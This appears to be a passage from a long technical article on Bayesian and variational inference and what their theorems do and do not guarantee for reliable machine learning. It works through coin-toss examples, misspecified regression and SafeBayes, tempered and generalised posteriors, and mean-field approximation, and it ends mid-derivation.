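# Bayesian Methods and Variational Inference as Foundations for Provably Reliable Machine Learning

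## What Bayesian and variational methods promise

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data that represents the learner's knowledge as a probability distribution over hypotheses. The learner starts with one distribution and updates it using Bayes' rule after observing data. Variational inference is a family of numerical methods for approximating the updated distribution when computing it exactly is impractical. Machine-learning researchers use both, mostly because they want a system that gives a measure of uncertainty with its answer.

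Both methods also come with theorems, which some researchers see as a route to provably reliable machine learning. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that this is needed because developers cannot test an AI system in every situation, so finding no bad behaviour in tests does not guarantee that the system is safe. A system that is safe by design would come with a quantitative safety guarantee, but they say that how to design one is still an open problem.

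### Bayes' rule and a coin

Suppose that a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ and that the tosses are independent. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis. The prior, p(θ), is the distribution over these hypotheses before the data. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the data y if θ is the true value. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over hypotheses after the data:

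$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)}{p(y)}, \qquad p(y) = \int p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)\,d\theta .$$

The denominator p(y), called the evidence, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. It only rescales the result so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

If the prior is uniform, treating all values of θ as equally probable, and 100 tosses give 60 heads, the posterior is proportional to θ⁶⁰(1 − θ)⁴⁰. This is the Beta(61, 41) distribution, whose parameters are the number of heads plus one and the number of tails plus one. Its mean is 61/102, or 0.598, and 95% of its probability lies between roughly 0.50 and 0.69, a range called a 95% credible interval. The probability that the coin favours heads is about 0.98.

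To predict further tosses, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all values of θ, weighted by the posterior. The resulting posterior predictive distribution gives a single toss a 0.598 probability of heads, the same as the posterior mean. It gives ten heads in a row a probability of 0.0077, nearly a third more than the 0.0059 from plugging in θ = 0.598, because the posterior gives some probability to coins with a stronger bias. Ignoring the uncertainty about θ therefore underestimates the chance of a long run.

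The speed of learning is easiest to see with only two hypotheses, θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.5, equally probable at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. On a logarithmic scale these contributions add up. If 0.6 is the truth, the average gain per toss is

$$0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8 = 0.0201$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This number is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it generally changes when they swap places. The coin is a case of a general fact that Bengio and colleagues use: with independent observations from one source, the log odds of the true hypothesis against a rival grow on average by the KL divergence between them at every observation.

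Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 4.61 nats, so the average log odds reach that level after about 229 tosses. Even then, the evidence would favour the fair coin in around 7% of runs. The number of tosses needed depends heavily on how different the hypotheses are. Telling a bias of 0.51 from a fair coin with the same confidence takes about 23,000 tosses.

### What holds when the model is right

A model is well-specified if its set of hypotheses contains the process that generated the data, and misspecified otherwise. Most of the classical theorems assume a well-specified model and an exact posterior.

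One promise concerns coverage, the share of a procedure's intervals that contain the truth over many repetitions of the data. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) gives the short argument that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. If θ is drawn from the prior and the data y are then drawn from the likelihood, the pair has the same joint distribution as if y had been drawn first and θ then drawn from the posterior. So, whatever the data are, the true θ falls in the 95% credible interval with probability 0.95. The argument doesn't require a large sample or a smooth model.

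Calibration holds only on average over the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to the practice of Bayesian data analysis, warns that it in general fails to hold for any single parameter value. A model that Cai and colleagues use as a test case shows the size of the effect. The unknown θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a single measurement y has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The 95% credible interval is y/2 ± 1.39. If the true θ is 0, the centre of the prior, the interval contains it in 99.4% of repetitions, but this falls to 78% at θ = 2 and 41% at θ = 3. The average over the whole prior is still exactly 95%, since values like 3 are rare under it, but a user who keeps encountering such values will get coverage well below 95%.

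A posterior is consistent at a true value θ if its probability concentrates in ever smaller neighbourhoods of θ as data accumulate. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) explain in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that this holds for the coin exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every open interval around θ. The uniform prior meets this condition. If the prior is confined to values up to 0.5 and the true value is 0.6, the posterior will never concentrate around 0.6, however many times the coin is tossed.

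Joseph Doob proved the first general theorem of this kind in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that different parameter values imply different distributions of the data. It also requires a technical condition that usually holds. The posterior is then consistent at every parameter value except those in a set with prior probability zero.

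How reassuring this is depends on the exceptional set. Critics have pointed out that a prior with all its mass on a single point satisfies the theorem but is consistent only at that point. Miller attributes this to a badly chosen prior. With finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptional set has zero volume. But Miller acknowledges that Doob's theorem cannot be used to determine whether a given value belongs to the set, and *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) describes this as the major drawback that led statisticians to reconsider Doob's approach.

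Lorraine Schwartz filled the gap in 1965 with conditions that refer to a particular true distribution. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) compares the two theorems. Schwartz's theorem requires statistical tests that separate the truth from everything outside a neighbourhood of it, with error probabilities that shrink to zero as data accumulate. The prior must also give positive probability to the distributions within any KL divergence of the truth, however small. If both conditions hold, the posterior concentrates in that neighbourhood, but the conditions are not necessary. Kleijn's counterexample is a distribution on an interval of known length and unknown location, for which no prior can meet the KL condition but the posterior is still consistent.

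The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes how wide the posterior should be as data accumulate, which neither theorem above does. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics* (Castillo, 2024) traces it back to Laplace, who in 1774 studied the same example of a coin with a uniform prior. He proved that as the number of tosses n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the observed share of heads, with variance θ₀(1 − θ₀)/n, where θ₀ is the true probability of heads. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, using 0.6 for the unknown θ₀ gives a 95% interval from 0.504 to 0.696, close to the exact one.

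The modern theorem covers models with a fixed number of parameters. The log-likelihood must vary smoothly near the truth and respond to every parameter, tests like those of Schwartz must exist, and the prior density must be continuous and positive at the true value. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution with the smallest variance that efficient estimators attain, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. Castillo concludes that, in the limit, a 95% credible interval is also a 95% confidence interval, which contains the fixed true value in 95% of repetitions without averaging over the prior. In the normal example above, increasing the number of measurements from one to 100 raises the coverage at θ = 3 from 41% to 94%.

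### The warning about many parameters

Much of this depends on the number of parameters being fixed and finite. Diaconis and Freedman collected examples of what goes wrong otherwise. In the simplest, a die has infinitely many faces, so the unknown is a probability distribution on the positive integers. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior for this problem that gives positive probability to every open neighbourhood of the truth, here a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. The posterior nevertheless converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, so a Bayesian who starts from this prior will become "more and more convinced of the wrong answer".

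Freedman later proved that such failures are typical, in the sense that the pairs of prior and truth for which the posterior is consistent form a topologically negligible set. Kleijn argues that the failures show only that a condition on the prior was missing, and do not warrant the general distrust of Bayesian methods that followed. Schwartz had already found such a condition. Diaconis and Freedman also describe a class of consistent priors for the infinite die.

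Bayesians usually replied that nobody would ever use Freedman's prior. Diaconis and Freedman admitted that Freedman had built it "with malice aforethought", and produced a case closer to practice. Someone measures a quantity with errors of unknown distribution, and puts a normal prior on the quantity and a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for an unknown distribution, on the distribution of the errors. For some error distributions with three peaks, the Bayes estimate is about equally likely to settle near either of two wrong values, one on each side of the truth. The plain average of the measurements would converge to the true value.

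Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, found a subtler problem in an even simpler setting, with infinitely many unknown means, each observed with normal noise and given a normal prior. The posterior is consistent, but the posterior distribution of the total squared error never comes to match its distribution over repeated samples, so credible sets are not guaranteed their stated coverage. Most of the difficulty already appears when the number of means grows only as the square root of the sample size. The result also matters for large finite models, because the data swamp the prior only when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. A model with more parameters than observations is far from meeting that condition.

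### What coherence arguments establish

Other arguments for Bayesian inference don't rely on large samples. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox assumed that degrees of plausibility are real numbers and that they combine consistently, so that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. He argued that, up to a change of scale, they must then obey the rules of probability, though later authors had to add regularity conditions to make the proof rigorous. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose odds break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Later versions extend this argument to people who plan to revise their odds other than by Bayes' rule.

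A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under some. Abraham Wald showed in his complete class theorem that, under technical conditions, every admissible rule is the Bayesian rule for some prior or a limit of such rules.

These arguments require a learner's probabilities to be consistent with one another and its decisions to be consistent with its probabilities, but they don't require the probabilities to match the world. A gambler who is convinced that a coin lands heads nine times in ten might have a prior of Beta(900, 100). After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the gambler's posterior is Beta(960, 140), with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 0.89. If the coin's true probability of heads, θ, is 0.6, these beliefs are badly wrong, yet no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against them. Wald's standard is no stricter. Ignoring the tosses and always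 estimating θ as 0.9 is admissible, because no other rule does as well when θ is 0.9. A proof that a system reasons coherently is therefore weak evidence that its answers are accurate.

### Why exact posteriors are rare, and what replaces them

For the coin, the evidence p(y) has a closed form. Under the uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally probable, so the probability of 60 heads is 1/101. Few models have evidence that is this easy to calculate. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, give the example of a mixture model, in which each of n data points comes from one of K clusters with unknown centres. The evidence is a sum over all Kⁿ possible assignments of points to clusters, which is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ terms for three clusters and 100 points.

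Better formulas will not remove the difficulty in general. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in belief networks, which are graphs of variables linked by conditional probabilities. An algorithm that solved every such problem quickly would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) summarises their result as showing that even a crude approximation can be intractable in certain contexts. Both results concern the worst case, as the same paper stresses, so some methods may still work well on particular problems.

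Monte Carlo sampling avoids computing p(y). In its most common form, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a program moves among the hypotheses, spending time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. In a basic version, the program proposes a value near its current one and divides prior times likelihood at the new value by the same product at the current value, so p(y) cancels. If the new value is more probable, the program moves there; otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to this ratio. For the coin, the program always accepts a proposed step from 0.5 to 0.6, because 60 heads in 100 are 7.5 times as probable at 0.6 as at 0.5, and it accepts the reverse step about 13% of the time. The values along the path serve as a sample from the posterior.

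According to Blei and colleagues, MCMC guarantees exact samples in the limit of an endless run. The theorem does not specify when it is safe to stop a real run. Still, Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable complexity-theoretic assumptions, some distributions can be sampled quickly even though no fast algorithm can compute their probabilities.

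Variational inference gives up the asymptotic guarantee in return for speed. The analyst chooses a family of tractable distributions and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior in KL divergence. That divergence involves the posterior, which is the thing nobody can compute, but a few lines of algebra isolate the trouble. By definition,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid y)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\theta \mid y)],$$

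where the expectations are averages over θ drawn from q. Since p(θ | y) = p(θ, y)/p(y), the last term splits in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid y)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\theta, y)] + \log p(y).$$

Only log p(y) is out of reach, and it does not depend on q. Give the computable part, with its sign reversed, a name,

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\theta, y)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(\theta)],$$

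and the equation becomes

$$\log p(y) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid y)\big).$$

The KL divergence from q to the posterior is never negative, so the ELBO can never exceed log p(y), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. Maximising the ELBO minimises this divergence, and an ordinary optimiser can do it. The ELBO also equals the expected log-likelihood under q minus the KL divergence from q to the prior, so maximising it balances fit to the data against closeness to the prior.

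In the coin example, the log evidence is −ln 101, or −4.62. If q is the uniform prior, which ignores the data, the ELBO is −35.2, and the shortfall of 30.6 nats is the KL divergence from q to the posterior. If q is Beta(121, 81), which has nearly the right centre but only about half the variance, the ELBO is about −4.71, within 0.1 nats of the maximum. In a realistic problem nobody knows the maximum, so when an optimiser stops improving the ELBO, the final value does not show how large the remaining gap is.

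Blei and colleagues report that variational inference generally understates the variance of the posterior because of its objective. Its point estimates can still be good. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) proves that in a class of parametric models these estimates are asymptotically as efficient as maximum likelihood, even with the mean-field family, in which all parameters are independent.

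### Four kinds of guarantee

Writers on reliable machine learning use the word "guarantee" for at least four different things. The coin provides an example of each.

| Kind of guarantee | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A posterior probability | Given these 100 tosses, θ lies between 0.50 and 0.69 with probability 0.95 | The prior, the likelihood and an exact computation |
| Coverage | Over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals contain θ | A true model, and either an average over the prior or a large sample |
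| An error bound on new data | With 95% confidence, the rule "always guess heads" errs on at most 52% of future tosses | Independent tosses of the same coin, before and after |
| Closeness to the posterior | Beta(121, 81) lies within 0.1 nats of Beta(61, 41) | Some means of bounding the gap |

The error bound comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent observations, to the 40 wrong guesses in 100. It assumes that someone fixed the rule before seeing the tosses. PAC-Bayes certificates extend this kind of bound to predictors that depend on the data. The Hoeffding bound uses no prior, but its limit of 52% is worse than the error rate of blind guessing.

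No entry in the table implies the others. The gambler above has a valid posterior probability of 0.95 for an interval that misses the true value. Closeness to the exact posterior does not guarantee coverage either. The 95% interval of Beta(121, 81) runs from 0.53 to 0.67 and holds only about 83% of the exact posterior probability, even though the two distributions differ by a tenth of a nat. Coverage can also be useless in a particular case. For example, a procedure that reports "between 0 and 1" 95% of the time and an empty interval the rest of the time has exactly 95% coverage.

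### The premises of a reliability argument

A Bayesian theorem can establish that a working system is reliable only when combined with further premises about the model, the computation, the code and the conditions of use.

Bayesian methods need a good enough model. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, observes that Bayes' rule assumes a prior that exactly encodes the user's beliefs and a likelihood that exactly matches the source of the data, and that these assumptions almost never hold in practice. An imperfect prior tends to matter less as data accumulate. If the likelihood is wrong, however, the posterior settles on the hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence, its credible intervals lose their coverage, and more data generally do not help.

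The system's posterior must also be correct, or close enough for the purpose, and the code must implement the mathematics correctly. Failures of these two premises can produce the same output. Suppose a logging fault records every coin toss twice. The program receives 120 heads in 200 tosses and reports Beta(121, 81), the same distribution given above as an overconfident approximation. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a test for such errors, which runs the software on many simulated data sets and checks the results against the parameter values that generated them. The test assumes the model is right, so it cannot show whether it is, and the paper recommends separate checks of predictive performance for that. The test would also miss the logging fault if the fault were outside the code being tested.

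Finally, the data the system encounters in use must resemble the data it learned from. If someone swaps the coin after the hundredth toss, the interval from 0.50 to 0.69 does not apply to the new coin, even if the posterior for the old coin is exact and the code is correct. The error bound, which needed no prior, no longer holds either. No one could have predicted the swap from the original 100 tosses.

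## A linear regression with the wrong noise model

When the likelihood is wrong, the posterior may still settle on the hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a regression in which this fails to happen at ordinary sample sizes, even though the nearest hypothesis predicts well. Linear regression models an outcome Y as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise, and the standard version assumes that the noise has the same variance for all inputs. In the paper's data, the variance differs from point to point.

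### The experiment

In the simplest version of the experiment, a fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the input X is uniform between −1 and 1, and Y is pure normal noise with mean zero. On tails, X and Y are both zero. The analyst fits polynomials of degree 0 to 50, with a prior over the degree and standard priors on the coefficients and the noise variance.

Every hypothesis assumes constant noise, so the model is misspecified, but it contains the true average relationship, the flat line Y = 0. The hypothesis nearest to the true distribution in KL divergence combines this line with a noise variance half that of the noisy points. It is the simplest kind of hypothesis in the model and has substantial prior probability. It also has the smallest squared error of all the hypotheses and correctly predicts the size of that error.

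With 100 points, about half of them at zero, the posterior mean is a curve that swings away from the right line, even though the points at zero lie exactly on it. As data accumulate, most of the posterior probability moves to ever higher degrees. If the analyst removes the points at zero, the same method does very well.

The main experiments use 50 or 100 independent normal inputs instead of polynomials. The first four inputs have a coefficient of 0.1 and the rest have no effect, so the best hypothesis is no longer the simplest one. Half the points have a noise variance of 1/20, and the other half are again exactly zero. For comparison, Grünwald and van Ommen ran a version in which the model was correct, with a noise variance of 1/40 everywhere. Their prior favours small models. With at most 50 inputs, it gives 56% probability to using none and about 3% to using the first four. A uniform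 prior gave indistinguishable results.

When the model was correct, standard Bayes performed very well, with almost no difference between 50 and 100 inputs. When the noise model was wrong, its squared error with 50 inputs, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times the best achievable until roughly 100 observations. The posterior also overstated its own accuracy. Standard Bayes eventually recovered, but it needed a much larger sample with 100 inputs than with 50. AIC, BIC and cross-validation, three common ways to choose a model, also had severe problems with the same data.

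Existing theorems imply that Bayes must recover when the number of inputs is finite. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from the growing delay in their simulations that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, but the simulations don't prove this. Grünwald and John Langford proved such a failure in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

A further experiment removed the choice between models by always using all 50 inputs. The method was Bayesian ridge regression, in which a normal prior pulls each coefficient towards zero. Standard Bayes again predicted badly up to a certain sample size and then improved very slowly. Because the number of parameters is fixed, the large-sample theory does apply, but only at sample sizes far larger than a correct model would need.

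It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen concede that an analyst who plotted these data would probably choose another model. The effect is smaller but still present when the easy points are close to zero rather than exactly zero. They knew of one study on real data, in which standard Bayes somewhat outperformed a hybrid version of their repair on most data sets. That hybrid had also done poorly in their own experiment, so the study was not a clean test of the repair.

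### How a mixture of bad hypotheses wins

The explanation depends on the difference between two measures of error. The log-loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability density it gave to what happened. For a single regression hypothesis with noise variance σ², the expected log-loss is

$$\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

so at a given σ², a hypothesis with a lower log-loss also has a lower squared error. This link does not hold for an average of several hypotheses, which is what a Bayesian uses to predict.

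Bayes' rule scores each model by these averaged predictions. If M is the model with a given number of inputs, its evidence is the product of its successive predictions, so

$$-\log p(y \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, M).$$

Apart from the effect of the prior, the posterior is therefore highest for the model whose averaged predictions have the smallest total log-loss, even if no single hypothesis in that model is good.

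In the polynomial example, the complex curves all pass close to zero at X = 0, because half the data are there, but they disagree elsewhere. Their average prediction is therefore very narrow at X = 0 and wider at other inputs. This resembles the true, uneven noise more closely than any single hypothesis can.

For example, with the variances of the main experiment, suppose the averaged prediction has a variance of 1/400 at the easy points, a tenth of that of the best single hypothesis. It then gains ½ ln 10 = 1.15 nats at each easy point. Suppose also that at the noisy points it has the same variance as the best hypothesis, but its centre is so far off that its squared error doubles. It then loses 1 nat at each noisy point. On average it still gains 0.08 nats per observation, although its squared error is twice as large.

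Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log-loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. In one of their runs, the averaged prediction was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single hypothesis after about 90 observations. If the model and prior were right, the averaged prediction would lead a hypothesis drawn from the prior by K nats or more with probability at most e^(−K). For 30 nats, that probability is less than one in ten trillion, so such a lead is strong evidence that the model or prior is wrong.

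This kind of failure requires a model that is not convex, meaning that some mixtures of its hypotheses lie outside it. Adding all the mixtures would prevent the failure, but for regression that means allowing noise distributions with arbitrarily many components, which is impractical. Someone who only wants a low log-loss, for instance to compress data, has no reason to modify standard Bayes, because it is guaranteed to do nearly as well on that measure as the best hypothesis in the model, even when the model is wrong.

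### The SafeBayes repair

The proposed repair makes the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta)^{\eta}.$$

A rate of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. SafeBayes, an algorithm that Grünwald published in 2012, chooses the rate from the data as follows:

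1. Choose a grid of learning rates. The main experiments used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Compute the log-loss of each hypothesis on the new observation, and average these losses over the tempered posterior.
4. Add up the average losses over all observations, and select the rate with the smallest total.
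5. Use the tempered posterior at that rate.

Step 3 averages the losses of the hypotheses, whereas standard Bayes takes the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses assign densities of 0.1 and 1.9 to an observation. The averaged prediction has density 1 and a log-loss of 0, but the separate losses average 0.83. SafeBayes thus penalises a posterior whose hypotheses disagree and does not reward it for hypercompression. Maximising the evidence, as a Bayesian might naturally do to choose η, selects a rate close to 1 and does not help.

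In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4, so the 100 observations counted as much as 40 normally would. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations as in the correct-model version to reach the same accuracy, as expected when half the points carry little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes at choosing between models, but in ridge regression it did better even then, because the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied.

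The theorem for SafeBayes doesn't cover this experiment. It requires the ratio between the densities of any two hypotheses to stay below a fixed bound, which fails for normal noise. It also applies to the average of all the posteriors computed along the way, rather than the final one. The evidence that SafeBayes works for regression is therefore empirical. The rate SafeBayes selects also depends on the order of the data, even when that order has no meaning.

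### The right centre with the wrong width

In models with a fixed number of parameters, large-sample theory describes more precisely what a wrong likelihood does. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved the main theorem in 2012, extending the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to misspecified models. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, summarise it. Under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, which itself converges to the nearest hypothesis in KL divergence. The posterior covariance and the covariance of the estimate over repeated samples are approximately

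$$\frac{1}{n}V^{-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}.$$

Here V is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the expected negative log-likelihood at the nearest hypothesis, and Λ is the covariance of the gradient for one observation. The expression on the right is the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, V equals Λ and the two covariances agree. Otherwise they generally differ, and the coverage of credible intervals can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

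Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from n measurements with a flat prior, assuming an error variance of 1 when it is really 4. Then V = 1 and Λ = 4. The 95% credible interval is the sample average plus or minus 1.96/√n, but the average has a standard deviation of 2/√n. The interval contains the true mean only when the average is within 0.98 standard deviations of it, which happens 67% of the time. Collecting more data narrows the interval but leaves the coverage at 67%. A learning rate of 1/4 makes the coverage exactly 95%.

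An interval with the correct width can still settle on the wrong value if the nearest hypothesis is wrong about the quantity of interest. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (Nachman and Thaler, 2026) points out that sandwich intervals also shrink to zero width as data accumulate, so they can converge on a wrong value. In simulated particle collisions, the true strength of the strong nuclear force was 0.16 in the simulator's units. A model with two other settings wrong gave estimates of about 0.156, and its standard intervals kept narrowing around that value.

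Their remedy divides the log-likelihood ratio by a measure of how badly the best-fitting model fits. This has the same effect as lowering the learning rate as evidence against the model builds up. With 25,000 simulated events, the method gave the data the weight of about 480 events, and the interval still included the true value. Nachman and Thaler acknowledge that the interval can miss the true value if the bias is large enough. If the intervals are centred correctly, they are too wide and their coverage approaches 100%.

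### Brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) shows that if the data are continuous and measured finely enough, an arbitrarily small change to the model and prior can move the posterior estimate of a quantity to almost any value in its possible range. The size of the change is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The result also holds for models that agree on a finite number of averages.

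Suppose we model 100 measurements, which average about 0, as normal with mean θ and variance 1. We mark an interval one millionth wide around each recorded measurement. Then, under every hypothesis except those with θ near 7, we move the probability in these intervals elsewhere. This changes each hypothesis by at most 0.00004 in total variation, but it makes the recorded data impossible unless θ is near 7. The posterior therefore moves there entirely, provided the prior gives that region any probability.

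The theorem is about the worst case, so a guarantee for every model within a small total variation distance would have to cover this perturbed model. It is fair to object that the perturbation depends on data nobody has seen in advance and that no scientist would propose such a model, but this is an objection to using brittleness to predict what usually happens.

Another reply is that total variation is the wrong measure of closeness. Allowing each density to change by at most 0.1% at every point rules out the construction, and 100 observations can then change the posterior odds between two hypotheses by a factor of at most about 1.22. But this kind of closeness is much harder to verify, because it must hold everywhere, including in regions with few data. Owhadi and colleagues note that Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes.

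Miller and David Dunson's coarsened posterior changes the inference instead. As Jewson describes it, the method conditions on the data falling in a neighbourhood of the observed values rather than on the exact values, so tiny gaps in a density no longer matter. If KL divergence defines the neighbourhood, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with learning rate α/(α + n), which means the data never count for more than α observations, however large n becomes. The analyst sets α according to how far they trust the model.

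### Choosing the learning rate

The right learning rate depends on what the analyst wants from the posterior. In the example with true variance 4, a rate of 1/4 gives correct coverage for the mean at every sample size. Minimizing log-loss when predicting the next measurement requires a rate of about 1/(3n), because the assumed noise variance is only 1 and uncertainty about the mean has to add the other 3. With 100 measurements, this rate is about 1/300, and the resulting interval for the mean is far too wide.

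Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) found something similar in the simulations in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*. They fitted regressions that left out a relevant input and tracked the selected rates as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 observations. The rate chosen by SafeBayes settled near a constant, while Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the log-loss on held-out points, chose rates that fell roughly as 1/n. They also prove that the tempered posterior approaches a normal distribution when the rate goes to zero more slowly than 1/n, and that this generally fails at 1/n itself. Cross-validation can therefore choose rates to which the theory that would justify the intervals does not apply.

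Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin's method targets coverage more directly, by estimating it. The method creates many artificial data sets by resampling the original one, then adjusts the learning rate until 95% of the resulting credible regions contain the estimate from the original data. Wu and Martin compared four methods for choosing the learning rate, including SafeBayes, and found that Syring and Martin's tended to give the best coverage, but that in some examples the misspecification was too severe for any of them.

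*Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) makes this method faster by reweighting one set of posterior samples instead of running a new computation for every artificial data set. When there are several parameters, the algorithm calibrates their average coverage. Sugasawa gives a heuristic argument for the criterion but no formal guarantee for the selected rate.

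An average can hide large differences. Suppose that the analyst measures two separate quantities equally often and assumes an error variance of 1 for both, but the true variances are 4 and 1. The 95% intervals then have the following coverage:

| Learning rate | Quantity with true variance 4 | Quantity with true variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 95% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 99.99% |

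No single rate gives both intervals 95% coverage. At 0.35 their coverage averages 95%, but one interval is above that and the other below. Tamano and Tomo (2025) state in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* that, in general, a single rate can match the posterior covariance to the sampling covariance only if Λ is proportional to V. Sugasawa relaxes the restriction for grouped data by giving each group its own rate.

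Tamano and Tomo replace the single number with a matrix. They take samples from the posterior, subtract their centre, multiply by a matrix that converts the posterior covariance into an estimate of the sandwich covariance, and add a centre back. They prove that, for a fixed number of parameters, the resulting intervals have the right coverage in the limit for any original learning rate in a fixed range. In a simulation with rates from 0.01 to 100, the coverage of the uncorrected 95% intervals fell from 100% to 10.5%, while the coverage of the corrected intervals stayed between 96.5% and 97%.

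This simulation had only one parameter, so it did not test the advantage of a matrix over a single rate. The estimator also deliberately shrinks towards zero, so the coverage is for its target of about 0.82 rather than the true coefficient of 2. The corrected intervals were well calibrated for that target, but they were only about 0.19 wide and lay far from the true coefficient.

### Posteriors built on other losses

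Tempering changes the weight of the likelihood but keeps its form. Other methods replace the likelihood altogether. They start from the fact that, among all distributions, the exact posterior maximises the ELBO, and so best balances low expected log-loss against closeness to the prior. Jewson explains that this criterion still makes sense when no hypothesis is true, provided the analyst accepts it as a measure of how good a set of beliefs is. The analyst can then replace the log-loss with another loss, which gives a generalised posterior.

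The usual reason for replacing log-loss is to limit the influence of outliers, since log-loss grows without bound as an observation becomes less probable. Suppose that 99 measurements look like standard normal noise around the true value of 0 and one faulty reading is 100. With a normal model of variance 1 and a flat prior, the posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, so it almost rules out 0. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, limits the influence of the faulty reading. If the loss becomes linear at an error of 1, the estimate moves to only about 0.015.

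A different loss generally leads to a different "nearest" parameter when the model is wrong, so the analyst has to decide which one is worth estimating. The posterior also no longer has a natural width, because doubling a loss narrows the posterior without changing which parameter minimises the loss. Jewson notes that these methods therefore need their own learning rate, and that most researchers again try to set it so that the posterior matches the sampling distribution of the estimate. Robust losses also address a different fault from the one in the regression experiment, where the points that led to the wrong Bayesian fit lay exactly on the right line.

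## A factorised approximation to a correlated posterior

In the regression above, the likelihood was wrong, and computing the posterior exactly did not help. Variational inference can produce intervals that are much too narrow even when the model is right. The simplest case is a normal posterior over two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Such posteriors arise in ordinary regression. If two inputs have a correlation of −0.9, the data determine the difference between their coefficients much more precisely than the sum, and with a flat prior the coefficients have a posterior correlation of 0.9.

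### The best factorised fit

The mean-field family contains only distributions of the form q₁(θ₁)q₂(θ₂), so no member can represent the correlation. To find the best member, hold q₂ fixed. The KL divergence from q₁q₂ to the posterior p is then smallest when q₁ is proportional to the exponential of log p averaged over q₂. Up to a constant,

$$\log p(\theta_1,\theta_2) = -\frac{d_1^2 - 1.8\,d_1 d_2 + d_2^2}{2(1-0.81)}, \qquad d_i = \theta_i - \mu_i .$$

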